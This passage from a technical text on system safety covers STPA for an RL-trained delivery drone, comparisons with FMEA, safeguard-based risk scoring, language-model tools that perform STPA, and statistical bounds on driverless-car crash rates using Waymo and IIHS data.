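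In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) applied a version of STPA to a simulated delivery drone. They modelled it on the Crazyflie 2.0, a palm-sized research quadcopter, with lidar, GPS and motion sensors. The drone takes off from a pad, crosses open air, flies through a forest and delivers a package. It may fly at up to 15 metres per second, must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, and must deliver within 0.5 metres of the target.

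#### Losses and hazards

The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent. For the drone these are death or injury, damage to property, damage to the drone, and failure of the mission. They then list the hazards that could lead to those losses:

- H-1: the drone comes too close to an obstacle or another aircraft
- H-2: the drone does not reach its destination
- H-3: the drone does not recover from an excessive manoeuvre

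In STPA, a hazard must be a state of the whole system that can lead to a loss and that the system never needs to be in. A gust of wind is not a hazard because it is outside the system, and a lidar fault is not one because it is a cause inside a component. Being airborne is not a hazard either, since a drone has to fly to do its job.

Reversing a hazard gives a system-level constraint. For H-1, Senczyszyn and colleagues require the drone to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, detect any breach of that distance, and act to prevent a collision.

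#### Control structure

Next the analysts draw who or what controls what. Senczyszyn and colleagues replace this step, for reasons that come later, but a conventional control structure for a delivery drone might look like this:

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating company | Remote supervisor | Sets wind limits, trains supervisors | Incident reports |
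| Remote supervisor | Flight computer | Starts, changes or aborts a delivery | Position, battery level, video |
| Flight computer | Motors | Steers around an obstacle, climbs, lands | Lidar, GPS, motion sensors |

Unlike the parts list for an FMEA, this structure includes people and organisations. Sulaman, Abbas and colleagues (2014), in *Hazard Analysis of Collision Avoidance System using STPA*, warn that the quality of the results depends directly on the quality of the diagram and the information in it. For example, if the analysts leave out a second company that flies drones in the same forest, they will miss cases in which the two companies' drones swerve into each other.

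#### Unsafe control actions

The analysts then take each command and ask how it could lead to a hazard. STPA has four standard prompts for this. Senczyszyn and colleagues obtained these results for the drone's obstacle-avoidance command:

| Prompt | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | UCA-1: The drone does not avoid a critical obstacle as it approaches | H-1 |
| Given | UCA-2: The drone makes an avoidance manoeuvre when no obstacle is present | H-3 |
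| Too early, too late or out of order | UCA-3: The drone does not start to avoid the obstacle with enough time to do so safely | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | UCA-4: The drone does not manoeuvre hard enough to keep a safe distance | H-1 |

The prompts resemble HAZOP guide words, but the analysts apply them only to commands. The prompts make it hard to skip a type of error, though an analyst can still fill in a row badly. UCA-4, for example, describes the strength of the manoeuvre, although its prompt is about duration. The table lacks an entry that matches this prompt, such as "the drone stops swerving before it has cleared the tree". It also lacks a case in which the command is right for one obstacle and wrong for another, such as swerving around a tree into the path of a second drone.

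#### Loss scenarios and constraints

A *loss scenario* explains why an unsafe control action could occur, or why a safe command could fail to have its effect. For UCA-3, fog might shorten the lidar's range. The lidar data might also arrive late, so that the tree is closer than the process model indicates. The computer might also give the command in time, but a gust might hold the drone back.

Finally, the analysts write constraints that would prevent the unsafe control actions. The constraint for UCA-3 might be "the drone must begin to avoid an obstacle while it can still clear it by 0.25 metres". Engineers can turn this into a required detection distance. Suppose the drone needs half a second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². At 15 m/s, it covers 7.5 metres before it reacts and another 15² / (2 × 5) = 22.5 metres while it stops. With the margin, it must detect the tree from just over 30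 metres away. At half the speed, just under 10 metres is enough. The company can therefore meet the constraint with a better sensor or a lower speed limit.

### When one network gives every command

A conventional drone has separate software for detecting obstacles, planning a path and driving the motors, so an analyst can find the command to avoid an obstacle. Senczyszyn and colleagues trained a single neural network that turns sensor readings directly into actions. Such a mapping from situations to actions is called a *policy*. They trained theirs by *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts the policy to increase the expected total

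*r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …*

where *rₜ* is the reward at step *t* and *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. They set *γ* to 0.99, so a penalty for a crash 100 steps ahead counts for about 37 percent of its full value. The policy learns about safety only through these rewards. If the designers leave a hazard out of them, training does nothing directly to prevent it.

The obstacle-avoidance command in the table describes behaviour that analysts can observe from outside, and it does not correspond to any part of this network. Senczyszyn and colleagues remark that "unsafe agent actions" might be a better term than "unsafe control actions". Their method, RL-STPA, therefore changes two of the steps by replacing the control diagram with phases of the mission and searching for loss scenarios by experiment.

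#### Mission phases

Senczyszyn and colleagues divided the drone's mission by time into three phases: takeoff and flight to the forest, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. Analysts can also find phases by grouping situations in which the network's internal activity is similar, or by asking experts. The researchers trained the policy on the whole mission so that it would learn to balance all the objectives, then tested it on one phase at a time.

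Dropping the diagram removes the supervisor and the operating company from the analysis, along with whatever they might do wrong. It also makes problems that span two phases, such as a branch that the drone meets while landing, easier to miss. A team could avoid much of this by keeping a conventional control structure in which the policy is a single box, and using phases only to analyse what happens inside that box.

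#### Perturbation tests

In a *perturbation test*, analysts disturb the operating conditions and check whether the policy still works. The method covers noisy, blocked or delayed sensors; slow or erratic motors; and wind, fog and moving obstacles. For the drone, Senczyszyn and colleagues report tests with wind and different obstacles.

They trained the policy for 20 million steps with a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, after 50 trials to choose its settings. In each test of obstacle avoidance, the drone started at a fixed distance from a tree and had to reach a point at the same distance on the other side. They scored its closeness to the tree with

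*penalty = −5 × (minimum distance − measured distance) / minimum distance*

With the required minimum of 0.25 metres, a drone that passes at 0.125 metres scores −2.5, and one that touches the tree scores −5. The success rates were as follows:

| Obstacle | Wind | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One tree | None | 100% |
| One tree | 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| One tree | 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| One tree | 9 m/s | 55% |
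| One tree | 18 m/s | 40% |
| Three trees | None | 90% |

Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to UCA-4. With three trees, the drone did not manoeuvre hard enough. In the 9 m/s wind, it sometimes manoeuvred too weakly and sometimes too strongly. They conclude that the policy is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with wind of up to 4.5 m/s and obstacles that do not vary in size.

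The results do not support that conclusion. The drone came closer than 0.25 metres to the tree even in the baseline runs with no wind. It did not crash, but by the analysts' definitions it reached hazard H-1 and broke the first system-level constraint. The plotted results also show only 20 flights per condition, so a 95 percent success rate means one failure. Even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 14 percent.

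The tests also do not cover combinations, such as wind with three trees. The number of combinations grows as quickly as it does for road scenarios. Senczyszyn and colleagues propose sampling the more important regions to limit the amount of testing, but someone must first decide which regions those are.

The last step of the method is to feed the findings back into training. Senczyszyn and colleagues added training stages of 3 million steps at each wind level and a penalty for coming too close to obstacles. They leave the results to future work, so there is no evidence yet that the cycle makes the drone safer. After retraining, a team also has to repeat the earlier tests, because learning to cope with wind could change how the drone behaves in still air.

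Senczyszyn and colleagues state that RL-STPA "cannot provide formal guarantees" for arbitrary neural policies. The tests may miss rare cases, the simulation may differ from a real forest, and a correlation between wind and crashes does not explain what the network is doing. Mathematical verification could give guarantees for some networks, but the researchers think it is very hard to scale and usually requires simplified policies.

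### People as controllers

STPA applies the same four prompts to people. For a supervisor who can take over from an automated vehicle, the command "take control" might give this table:

| Prompt | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | The supervisor does not take over when the vehicle fails to respond to a person in its path |
| Given | The supervisor takes over and cancels a manoeuvre that would have avoided the collision |
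| Too late | The supervisor takes over after the last point at which braking would help |
| Stopped too soon | The supervisor hands back control before the vehicle has detected the person |

The operator in Tempe braked only after the impact, so both "not given" and "too late" describe what happened. The loss scenarios are more useful than the label "human error" because they lead to things engineers can change. For example, the supervisor may have no feedback that anything is wrong, or the display may show that the vehicle has detected an object but not that it plans to drive on.

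Handover can also leave it unclear who is in control. The driver may assume that the computer will brake while the computer waits for the driver. In the collision-avoidance system that Sulaman and colleagues studied in 2017, the driver can step in during automatic braking to brake harder, but doing so switches off the automatic system for that emergency. If the driver brakes too gently, the car could lose the stronger braking that the computer would have applied. The researchers classed none of the hazards they found with FMEA or STPA as human error. They suggest that the system has little human input, but it is designed to pass control between a driver and a computer. Using STPA evidently does not guarantee that analysts will examine the driver's role.

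With remote assistance, the vehicle stops or waits and asks a distant person for help, so the command may arrive too late because that person is busy. Suppose one supervisor looks after 20 drones, and each needs 90 seconds of help once an hour. That is 30 minutes of work an hour, but nearly half of all requests will arrive while the supervisor is helping another drone. If a gust front reaches several drones at once, most will have to wait. One constraint might therefore be that a drone must always have enough battery to land without help.

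#### Advice that a person may reject

Sometimes the machine only recommends an action to a human. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a way to analyse such teams early in the design, on the left arm of the V-model. Their method is separate from STPA but examines the same exchange of commands and feedback.

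The analysts draw one loop for the person and one for the machine, each with the steps observe, orient, decide and act. They mark every point where information passes between the loops, apply a general list of failure modes to each point, and adapt the results to the application. Then they trace the causes and effects of each failure.

For the machine's output, the list consists of six questions:

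- *Accuracy*: how likely is an acceptable answer?
- *Bias*: do the unacceptable answers have a pattern?
- *Variability*: does the same input give the same answer each time?
- *Stability*: does a small change in the input change the answer a lot?
- *Uncertainty*: does the system take account of uncertain inputs and report its own uncertainty?
- *Robustness*: does performance decline gracefully near the edge of the intended conditions?

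For the person, the analysts ask whether someone might misuse, abuse or stop using the output.

Larwood and colleagues illustrate this with an invented assistant for air-traffic controllers that recommends where to fit an unplanned landing into the queue. The scenario is based on a real incident in December 2023, when a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. The assistant can fail if the recommended order keeps changing or if the controller cannot understand it in time. After several such failures, the controller may ignore the assistant even when it is right, or accept its advice without understanding it.

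Training that encourages controllers to trust the assistant would reduce disuse but could increase blind acceptance. Larwood and colleagues suggest calibrating trust and monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance. To make recommendations change less often, the designers could have the assistant keep its current order until a new one is clearly better, but this would delay changes the controller needs.

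The framework helps a team write down problems before building anything. Larwood and colleagues do not claim that their questions are exhaustive. The example is a demonstration on paper, so it does not show whether analysts find more problems with the framework than without it. The framework also deals with advice, so a team that analyses handover would have to add questions about who has control at each moment.

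### Does STPA find more than FMEA?

Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA and FMEA on their collision-avoidance system. They had already done the STPA for their 2014 paper, with two people doing the analysis and two others reviewing it. For the comparison, a different engineer did an FMEA from the same documents without looking at the earlier results. The two analyses took about the same time. The researchers then matched the hazards from both analyses and sorted them into types.

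The FMEA found 21 hazards and the STPA found 22, for a total of 30 distinct hazards. Both methods found similar types of hazards, mostly software errors and component failures, although some researchers had claimed that FMEA cannot identify software errors. STPA gave more detailed causes, particularly for delayed or missing signals between components. Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the methods complemented each other.

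Their text gives 9 hazards that only the STPA found, 8 that only the FMEA found and 13 that both found, but their list of matches has 11 that only the STPA found. The counts differ because two of the broader STPA hazards each match two FMEA hazards, so the overlap is 13 when counted in FMEA entries and 11 in STPA entries. The percentages they give for each type of hazard fit 11.

The study also covered only one system, and different people used each method. The FMEA engineer had 20 years of experience in industry, while the main STPA analyst had about five years in research. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the person, and similar totals could hide a real difference between the methods.

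Other comparisons favour STPA. According to Sulaman and colleagues, Ishimatsu and colleagues (2014) used it on an uncrewed Japanese cargo spacecraft and identified all the causes in the official fault-tree analysis, plus others that included software and system design problems. In another comparison, Fleming and colleagues examined a procedure for changing altitude over oceans and identified 19 safety requirements missing from two official documents. However, Sulaman and colleagues point out that people who had created or helped develop STPA carried out the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA. An analyst who already has the official analysis can also concentrate on what it lacks, which makes additions more likely whatever the method.

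The evidence supports using STPA and FMEA together. STPA is a sensible place to start when commands, software and people interact, and FMEA is still needed to analyse how individual parts fail.

#### What a count leaves out

These totals do not show how many hazards the analysts missed. Nobody knows how many hazards exist, so the share that a method finds cannot be calculated. The totals also depend on how finely the analysts divide hazards, as the two broad STPA entries show.

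After the 2014 analysis, Sulaman and colleagues hypothesised that STPA helps analysts with limited experience to find a "complete set of catastrophic hazards". The later FMEA of the same system contradicted this. It gave the highest severity rank to a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, which the STPA had missed.

The overlap between two analyses allows a rough estimate of what both missed. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. Counted in the broader STPA entries, the FMEA found 19 hazards, and the STPA found 11 of those, or 58 percent. If the STPA also found 58 percent of all the hazards, the total would be

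*22 × 19 / 11 = 38*

and the two methods together would have missed 8.

This assumes that finding a hazard with one method makes it no more or less likely that the other will find it. In practice, both methods tend to find the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones, which makes 38 too low. Both analyses also relied on the same system description, so they probably both missed hazards arising from anything it omitted. If the methods tend to find different hazards, 38 is too high. Even so, the estimate suggests that 30 is unlikely to be the full number.

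### Getting from scenarios to risk

STPA identifies what could go wrong but gives no likelihoods. It is a worst-case method, and Senczyszyn and colleagues assume that an unsafe control action always leads to its hazard. Analysing a large system can produce hundreds of scenarios, and a team with a limited budget has to decide which to address first.

Perturbation tests can supply part of the answer. The drone failed in 45 percent of runs in a 9 m/s wind, but the risk also depends on how often it flies in such a wind. Suppose that 80 percent of its encounters with trees happen in still air with no failures, 15 percent in a 4.5 m/s wind and 5 percent in a 9 m/s wind. The overall failure rate would be

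*(0.15 × 0.05) + (0.05 × 0.45) = 0.03*

or 3 in 100 encounters. Three quarters of that risk comes from the rarest condition, so refusing to fly in strong wind would help most.

#### Scoring the safeguards instead

In their master's thesis, *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*, which Leveson supervised, Gregorian and Yoo (2021) propose analysing risk without probabilities because, they argue, nobody can estimate them well for new systems. Their example is the Boeing 787 battery. Boeing predicted one failure in 10 million flight hours, but two fires occurred within 52,000 hours, nearly 400 times the predicted rate.

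They rate each loss scenario by the safeguards against it. A design change that makes the cause less frequent scores 3, a system that detects the cause and responds scores 2, and training or procedures score 1. The team adds the scores, counting each type of safeguard only once. Eliminating the cause altogether has a category of its own. To fit the result into the risk matrix of MIL-STD-882E, Gregorian and Yoo pair each total with one of the standard's words for probability:

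| Total score | Probability word |
|---|---|
| 0 | Frequent |
| 1 | Probable |
| 2 to 3 | Occasional |
| 4 to 5 | Remote |
| 6 | Improbable |

The drone example shows why this pairing is unsound. Suppose the designers fit stronger motors (3), add a wind sensor that makes the drone land (2), and train supervisors to check the forecast (1). The total is 6, so a crash caused by wind is rated "improbable". The score would be the same even if the new motors raised the success rate in a 9 m/s wind only from 55 to 56 percent. A cause that might occur once in a thousand years is rated "frequent" if nobody has added a safeguard against it. Two independent design measures score 3, the same as one, even if the second prevents most of the accidents that the first does not.

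The severity rating has a different problem. Each safeguard gets a severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (negligible), according to how bad the accident would be with that safeguard in place. The team averages these numbers and rounds down. Gregorian and Yoo discuss a mountain path from which a walker could fall to their death. A safety net makes the fall harmless, so with only a net the severity is 4. A guard rail makes falls less frequent but no less deadly, so its severity is 1. With both in place, the formula gives

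*(4 + 1) / 2 = 2.5, rounded down to 2*

Adding the rail raises the severity from negligible to critical, although the path is now safer. Both safeguards are design measures, so the probability rating stays at "occasional" and cannot offset the change. In their discussion, Gregorian and Yoo treat the severity with both safeguards in place as negligible, which contradicts their formula. Judging the severity once, with all the safeguards in place, would be a simple fix.

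Gregorian and Yoo acknowledge that they chose a simple scale for ease of use, and that people could manipulate the scores to make a project look safer. They recommend that different people score the safeguards and the severity. The scores can still help a team notice that its only protection against a scenario is training. But they describe the kinds of safeguard in place, not how well those safeguards work, so a team should not present them as probabilities.

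### Language models performing STPA

Working through every command takes a long time. Sulaman and colleagues needed about a week to find the unsafe control actions in their braking system and another two weeks to find the causes, though they were also doing other work and already had the diagram. Language models could do much of this faster, but they were poor at rating HARA cases in the SAFARI test.

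Tetteh and colleagues built a tool that divides the work between a language model and ordinary software. The model proposes the losses, hazards, controllers and commands. The software then creates four empty slots for each command, one per STPA prompt, and the model must fill each with an unsafe control action or explain why none applies. The model therefore cannot skip a prompt, but if it leaves out a controller or a command, the software creates no slots for the missing commands.

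A study published in July 2026 tested five models on an emergency-braking system, a medical infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. Claude Sonnet 4 listed the most unsafe control actions, with an average of 183 per system, and GPT-4o listed the fewest, with 45. With four slots per command and one entry per slot, 183 entries need at least 46 commands and 45 entries need at least 12. The gap can come from how many commands a model proposes or how many slots it dismisses as not applicable.

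Tetteh and colleagues repeated the runs with different random seeds for four of the models, and each model's results were fairly consistent. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and system, the number of unsafe control actions varied by no more than 12 percent of its average. A team that tested only one model could easily mistake this consistency for completeness, when another model might list four times as many unsafe control actions.

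The longer list is not necessarily better, since it may contain repetitions or trivial cases. Tetteh and colleagues measured thoroughness by counting entries and searching the text for keywords linked to 21 principles of good analysis. Neither measure shows whether an entry is correct or which hazards are missing. Experts would need to check the entries and analyse the same systems independently to establish that. The five models date from 2024 and 2025, so the numbers probably do not describe the best current ones.

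Comparing models is difficult because they can use different names for the same controllers. An early version of the tool matched items by their identifiers and reported total disagreement in such cases. The current version matches items that share enough words. Comparing items by meaning instead raised the match rate by 43 to 61 percentage points, which means that much of the apparent disagreement was in wording.

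In a separate test, Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis, for instance by inviting the model to invent a citation or skip a prompt. Adding the 21 principles to the model's instructions raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference.

They also ran an STPA on the tool itself, treating the language model, the software checks and the engineer as controllers. This identified hazards such as emailing a report with unresolved errors, and the tool now blocks such reports unless the engineer records a reason for overriding the block. However, when DeepSeek-V3 returned eight incomplete answers, the tool logged them and marked the slots "not applicable". An engineer who reads only the finished table could conclude that the command is safe in those cases, when nobody has analysed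 them. A separate "no answer" mark would prevent this confusion.

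## Bounding accident rates with test and road data

Hazard analysis produces lists and ratings but does not measure how often the finished system hurts someone. A team can estimate that rate by counting accidents in testing or service and dividing by the miles or hours of operation. But serious accidents are rare, so the team often has to draw its conclusion from a count of zero.

### What a clean record proves

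Suppose a car's rate of fatal accidents is *r* per mile. Its chance of driving *n* miles without one is

*(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)*

This chance falls to 5 percent when *rn* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

*n ≈ 3 / r*

After that many miles without a death, the team can claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below *r*. This means that a car with a rate of *r* or higher would have had at least one death over that distance at least 95 percent of the time. It does not mean that the car has a 95 percent chance of being safe enough, because that chance also depends on how likely the car was to be safe enough before the test.

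In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, took 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the rate for American drivers. Showing that a car does better takes 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, the team needs the distance at which a car with the human rate would have one death or none only 5 percent of the time:

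*e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.05, where m = rn*

The solution is *m* ≈ 4.74, which gives about 435 million miles. The team has to choose its distance in advance. If it plans to stop at 275 million miles but continues to 435 million after a death, a car with the human death rate has two chances to pass and will pass 7.6 percent of the time.

Demonstrating a modest improvement takes much more driving. RAND puts the distance at 5 billion miles for a car that is 20 percent safer than human drivers. Over that distance, we would expect about 54 deaths with human drivers and about 43 with the car. A count of 43 typically varies by about 6.6 (its square root) through chance, and the gap of 11 is just large enough to rule out chance with 95 percent confidence.

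*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this calculation and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small counts. The error is small at 43 deaths, where an exact calculation gives 5.1 billion miles, but large at one death, where the normal approximation gives 243 million miles instead of 435 million.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release, because existing fleets would need tens or hundreds of years to drive the required distances. Waymo (2026) reports that its driverless taxis now cover more than 4 million miles a week in several US cities. At that rate, they would cover the shortest of those distances, 275 million miles, in about 16 months, and 5 billion miles in about 24 years.

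#### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes a constant rate, which requires the software and the driving conditions to stay the same throughout.

The bound also assumes that accidents are independent. If a fault appears only in hailstorms, the fleet may drive for years without a crash and then have 20 in one afternoon. If those years included only two hailstorms, the fleet's millions of miles contain only two tests for that fault.

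Finally, the test miles must represent the miles driven in service. Suppose the accident rate is five times as high at night as by day. If a fleet drives 5 percent of its test miles at night but 30 percent of its service miles at night, its accident rate in service will be 1.8 times its rate in testing.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, accept the model as a reasonable approximation in many practical cases. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system-safety mailing list, one of their group concedes that the assumptions are normally wrong. He still finds the calculation useful as a best case, because a claim is too optimistic if the mileage cannot support it even when every mile counts as relevant.

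### When the target is too strict to test

By the same formula, demonstrating the airliner limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours requires 3 billion failure-free hours. A thousand test units running day and night would need about 340 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli conclude from calculations like this that statistical methods cannot establish such rates for software. One of the two alternatives they consider is to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the decline in failures as programmers fix bugs, but these models also need too much testing.

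The other way is to write two versions of the program separately and test each one. If they failed independently, each would need to fail only about once in 32,000 hours, which takes 95,000 hours of testing to demonstrate. Butler and Finelli challenge the assumption of independence. Two programmers may misread the same requirement in the same way, and showing that both versions fail together less than once per billion hours again takes 3 billion hours of testing. BMW's separate sensor tests also save effort by assuming independent failures.

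Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finds that the reliability levels that can be justified scientifically are "relatively modest". He and Lorenzo Strigini similarly argue that no feasible amount of failure-free testing would give enough confidence that a system meets "ultra-high" reliability requirements.

Showing even modest levels of reliability can be useful. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that a team that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Suppose the parcel depot's vans make 1,000 trips a day. A month without a failure would show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 trip in 10,000 fails, which would still allow up to 36 failures a year.

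Some developers instead count more frequent events, such as *disengagements*, in which a human driver takes over from the car. Zhao and colleagues accept extrapolating the disengagement trend for planning but not for safety claims. The count may fall because the car has improved or because the drivers have become less watchful, as the operator in Tempe had.

### What earlier evidence can add

Before a test, a team usually has some evidence about the system's safety. For example, it may have verified a simple emergency brake mathematically or tested the software in simulation. In *Bayesian inference*, the assessor uses this evidence to assign a probability to each possible accident rate. These probabilities form the *prior*, which the assessor then updates with the test results.

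With few or no accidents to learn from, the answer depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, which nobody can justify in detail. Zhao and colleagues therefore use *conservative Bayesian inference*, which asks the assessor for only three numbers:

- the engineering goal *ε*, a very low accident rate that the developers aimed for
- the confidence *θ* that the car meets this goal, before any road testing
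- a floor below which no car's rate could go, because a tyre can always burst

Many priors fit these three numbers. The method uses whichever of them gives the least favourable result. If there are no deaths, the worst case is a car that either just meets the goal or is only just worse than the rate *p* that the team wants to claim. The miles needed for 95 percent confidence are then

*n = ln(19 × (1 − θ) / θ) / (p − ε)*

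Zhao and colleagues set *p* at the human rate and *ε* at a hundredth of it. They report the results for 10 and 90 percent prior confidence, and the formula gives the other two:

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than people | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

The result depends heavily on the prior. In the last row, an assessor who starts out 95 percent sure needs no test. Even in the 90 percent row, the road test adds little, because a car as dangerous as a human driver would complete 69 million miles without a death 47 percent of the time. The rest of the confidence has to come from the evidence for the prior, and 90 percent confidence in a hundredfold improvement is a strong claim about a car with learned perception. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on safety subsystems simple enough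 to verify, and on how often similar systems with similar evidence later turned out to be sound.

The method also cannot support any claim stricter than the engineering goal, however long the car drives without a death. This limit is sensible because the assessor gave no reason to believe the car is safer than that goal.

A single death changes the result greatly. With 90 percent prior confidence, the formula of Zhao and colleagues then requires about 1.6 billion miles to claim the human rate, compared with 435 million in the ordinary calculation. The difference comes from the floor on the death rate, which they set at one death per million billion miles. After a death, the least favourable prior puts a good car's death rate at this floor. A death in such a car would be almost impossible, so the death counts as strong evidence that the car is a bad one. Raising the floor a thousandfold, to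 one death per thousand billion miles, cuts the requirement to about 920 million. A team that expects any accidents should justify the floor as carefully as the other two numbers.

### Simulating the rare cases

Simulation lets engineers create dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to occur on the road. According to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation by 2020. Putting 10 billion into the formula *3 / r* would give a very low bound on the accident rate in simulation, but not on the rate on real roads.

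*Scenario-based* estimation divides the driving into types of encounter. The accident rate is then the sum over all types of

*how often the encounter occurs × the chance of a crash when it does*

Road data supplies the first number and simulation the second. Engineers do not have to simulate the uneventful miles in between.

*Importance sampling* goes further by simulating hard cases more often than they occur, then correcting the estimate for the difference. Suppose 1 pedestrian encounter in 10,000 is hard, and the car crashes in a tenth of the hard encounters and never in the others. The crash risk is then 1 in 100,000 encounters. Engineers who sample encounters at their natural frequency would need about 5 million simulations to estimate this risk to within roughly 14 percent.

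They could instead make half of 1,000 simulations hard and expect about 50 crashes. Each crash gets a weight equal to its real frequency divided by its frequency in the test:

*weight = 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002*

*estimated risk = 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00001*

This gives the right answer with the same precision using a five-thousandth of the simulations. The method fails if the engineers never sample a condition in which the car crashes, since no weight can correct for a crash that never appears. It also becomes unstable if they sample a dangerous condition too rarely, because one crash with a very large weight can then dominate the estimate.

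The weights are only as accurate as the assumed frequencies. If hard encounters actually make up 3 in 10,000, the true risk is three times the estimate. Running more simulations would narrow the margin of error but would not correct the estimate.

The following invented figures show how such an error carries into a total:

| Encounter | Times per million miles | Chance of a crash | Crashes per million miles |
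|---|---|---|---|
| Person uses a marked crossing | 20,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02 |
| Person steps out from behind a van | 50 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 |
| Person pushes a bicycle across a dark road | 2 | 1 in 20 | 0.10 |
| Total | | | 0.17 |

The total rises to 0.21 if people use marked crossings three times as often as assumed, and to 0.37 if they push bicycles across dark roads three times as often as assumed. The bicycle encounter is the rarest and the hardest to count, and it has the largest effect on the total. Two sightings in a million miles of driving are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true frequency anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2 per million miles, so the total could lie between about 0.08 and 0.43. An encounter that nobody has listed adds nothing to the total, however dangerous it is.

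The crash probabilities can be wrong too, for example if simulated pedestrians are easier to detect than real ones. Replaying recorded road encounters in the simulator is one way to check this, although most of those encounters will be ordinary.

### The crash record of driverless taxis

Outsiders can calculate a meaningful crash rate only for Waymo, because other companies publish few or no mileage figures. US companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but no national rule requires them to report miles driven.

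The largest peer-reviewed comparison appears to be a 2025 study by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the study's main result as a fall in several types of crash, especially collisions between vehicles at intersections. An earlier paper from the same group covered 7.1 million miles.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), is the most important check from outside Waymo. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million, while human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower (ratio 0.32, 95 percent interval 0.25 to 0.40). Kusano and colleagues analysed much of the same driving, and the mileage comes from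 their paper, so the agreement between the two studies supports the methods more than it adds evidence about the cars.

Insurance claims are another measure. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo covering 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have modern driver assistance, the figures were 86 and 90 percent fewer.

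The most recent figures, up to June 2026, come from Waymo's own website and cover 271.3 million miles:

| Comparison | Author | Miles | Measure | Reduction | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano, 2024 | Waymo | 7.1 million | Police-reported crashes; injury crashes | 55%; 80% | Peer-reviewed |
| Swiss Re | Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Property claims; injury claims | 88%; 92% | Under review in March 2026 |
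| Teoh and colleagues | IIHS | 50 million | Crashes a person would report | 68% | Preprint |
| Waymo website | Waymo | 271.3 million | Injury crashes; serious-injury crashes | 82%; 95% | Updates of a peer-reviewed method |

The reductions vary greatly by type of crash. Waymo gives these counts of crashes with any injury, regardless of fault, with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance:

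| Crash type | Expected | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Waymo's rate of front-to-rear crashes is half the expected rate, but these crashes make up nearly half of its total, compared with about a sixth of the expected total, because other types fell even further below expectation. A larger share of one crash type therefore doesn't show that its rate has risen. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types for all companies because this doesn't require mileage data, and it acknowledges that the comparison doesn't measure crash rates.

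Teoh and colleagues separate the front-to-rear crashes by which vehicle hit the other. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead twice, a rate 91 percent below the human rate. Other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars from behind 13 times, a rate 40 percent below the human rate, but the interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.35 to 1.03, which narrowly includes 1, or no difference.

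#### How the benchmark shapes the result

Automated-vehicle companies had to report almost any contact during these years, but people often do not report minor crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read every report and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They answered "yes" for 25 of the 372 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars and "maybe" for another 39, and counted both groups.

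The crash rate depends heavily on that judgement. The 25 clear cases alone would give 0.5 crashes per million miles. All 372 would give 7.4, well above the human rate of 4.06, but the comparison would be unfair because the human figure leaves out unreported crashes. Including the "maybe" cases was cautious. At least two of the three authors had to agree on each decision, or all three discussed it.

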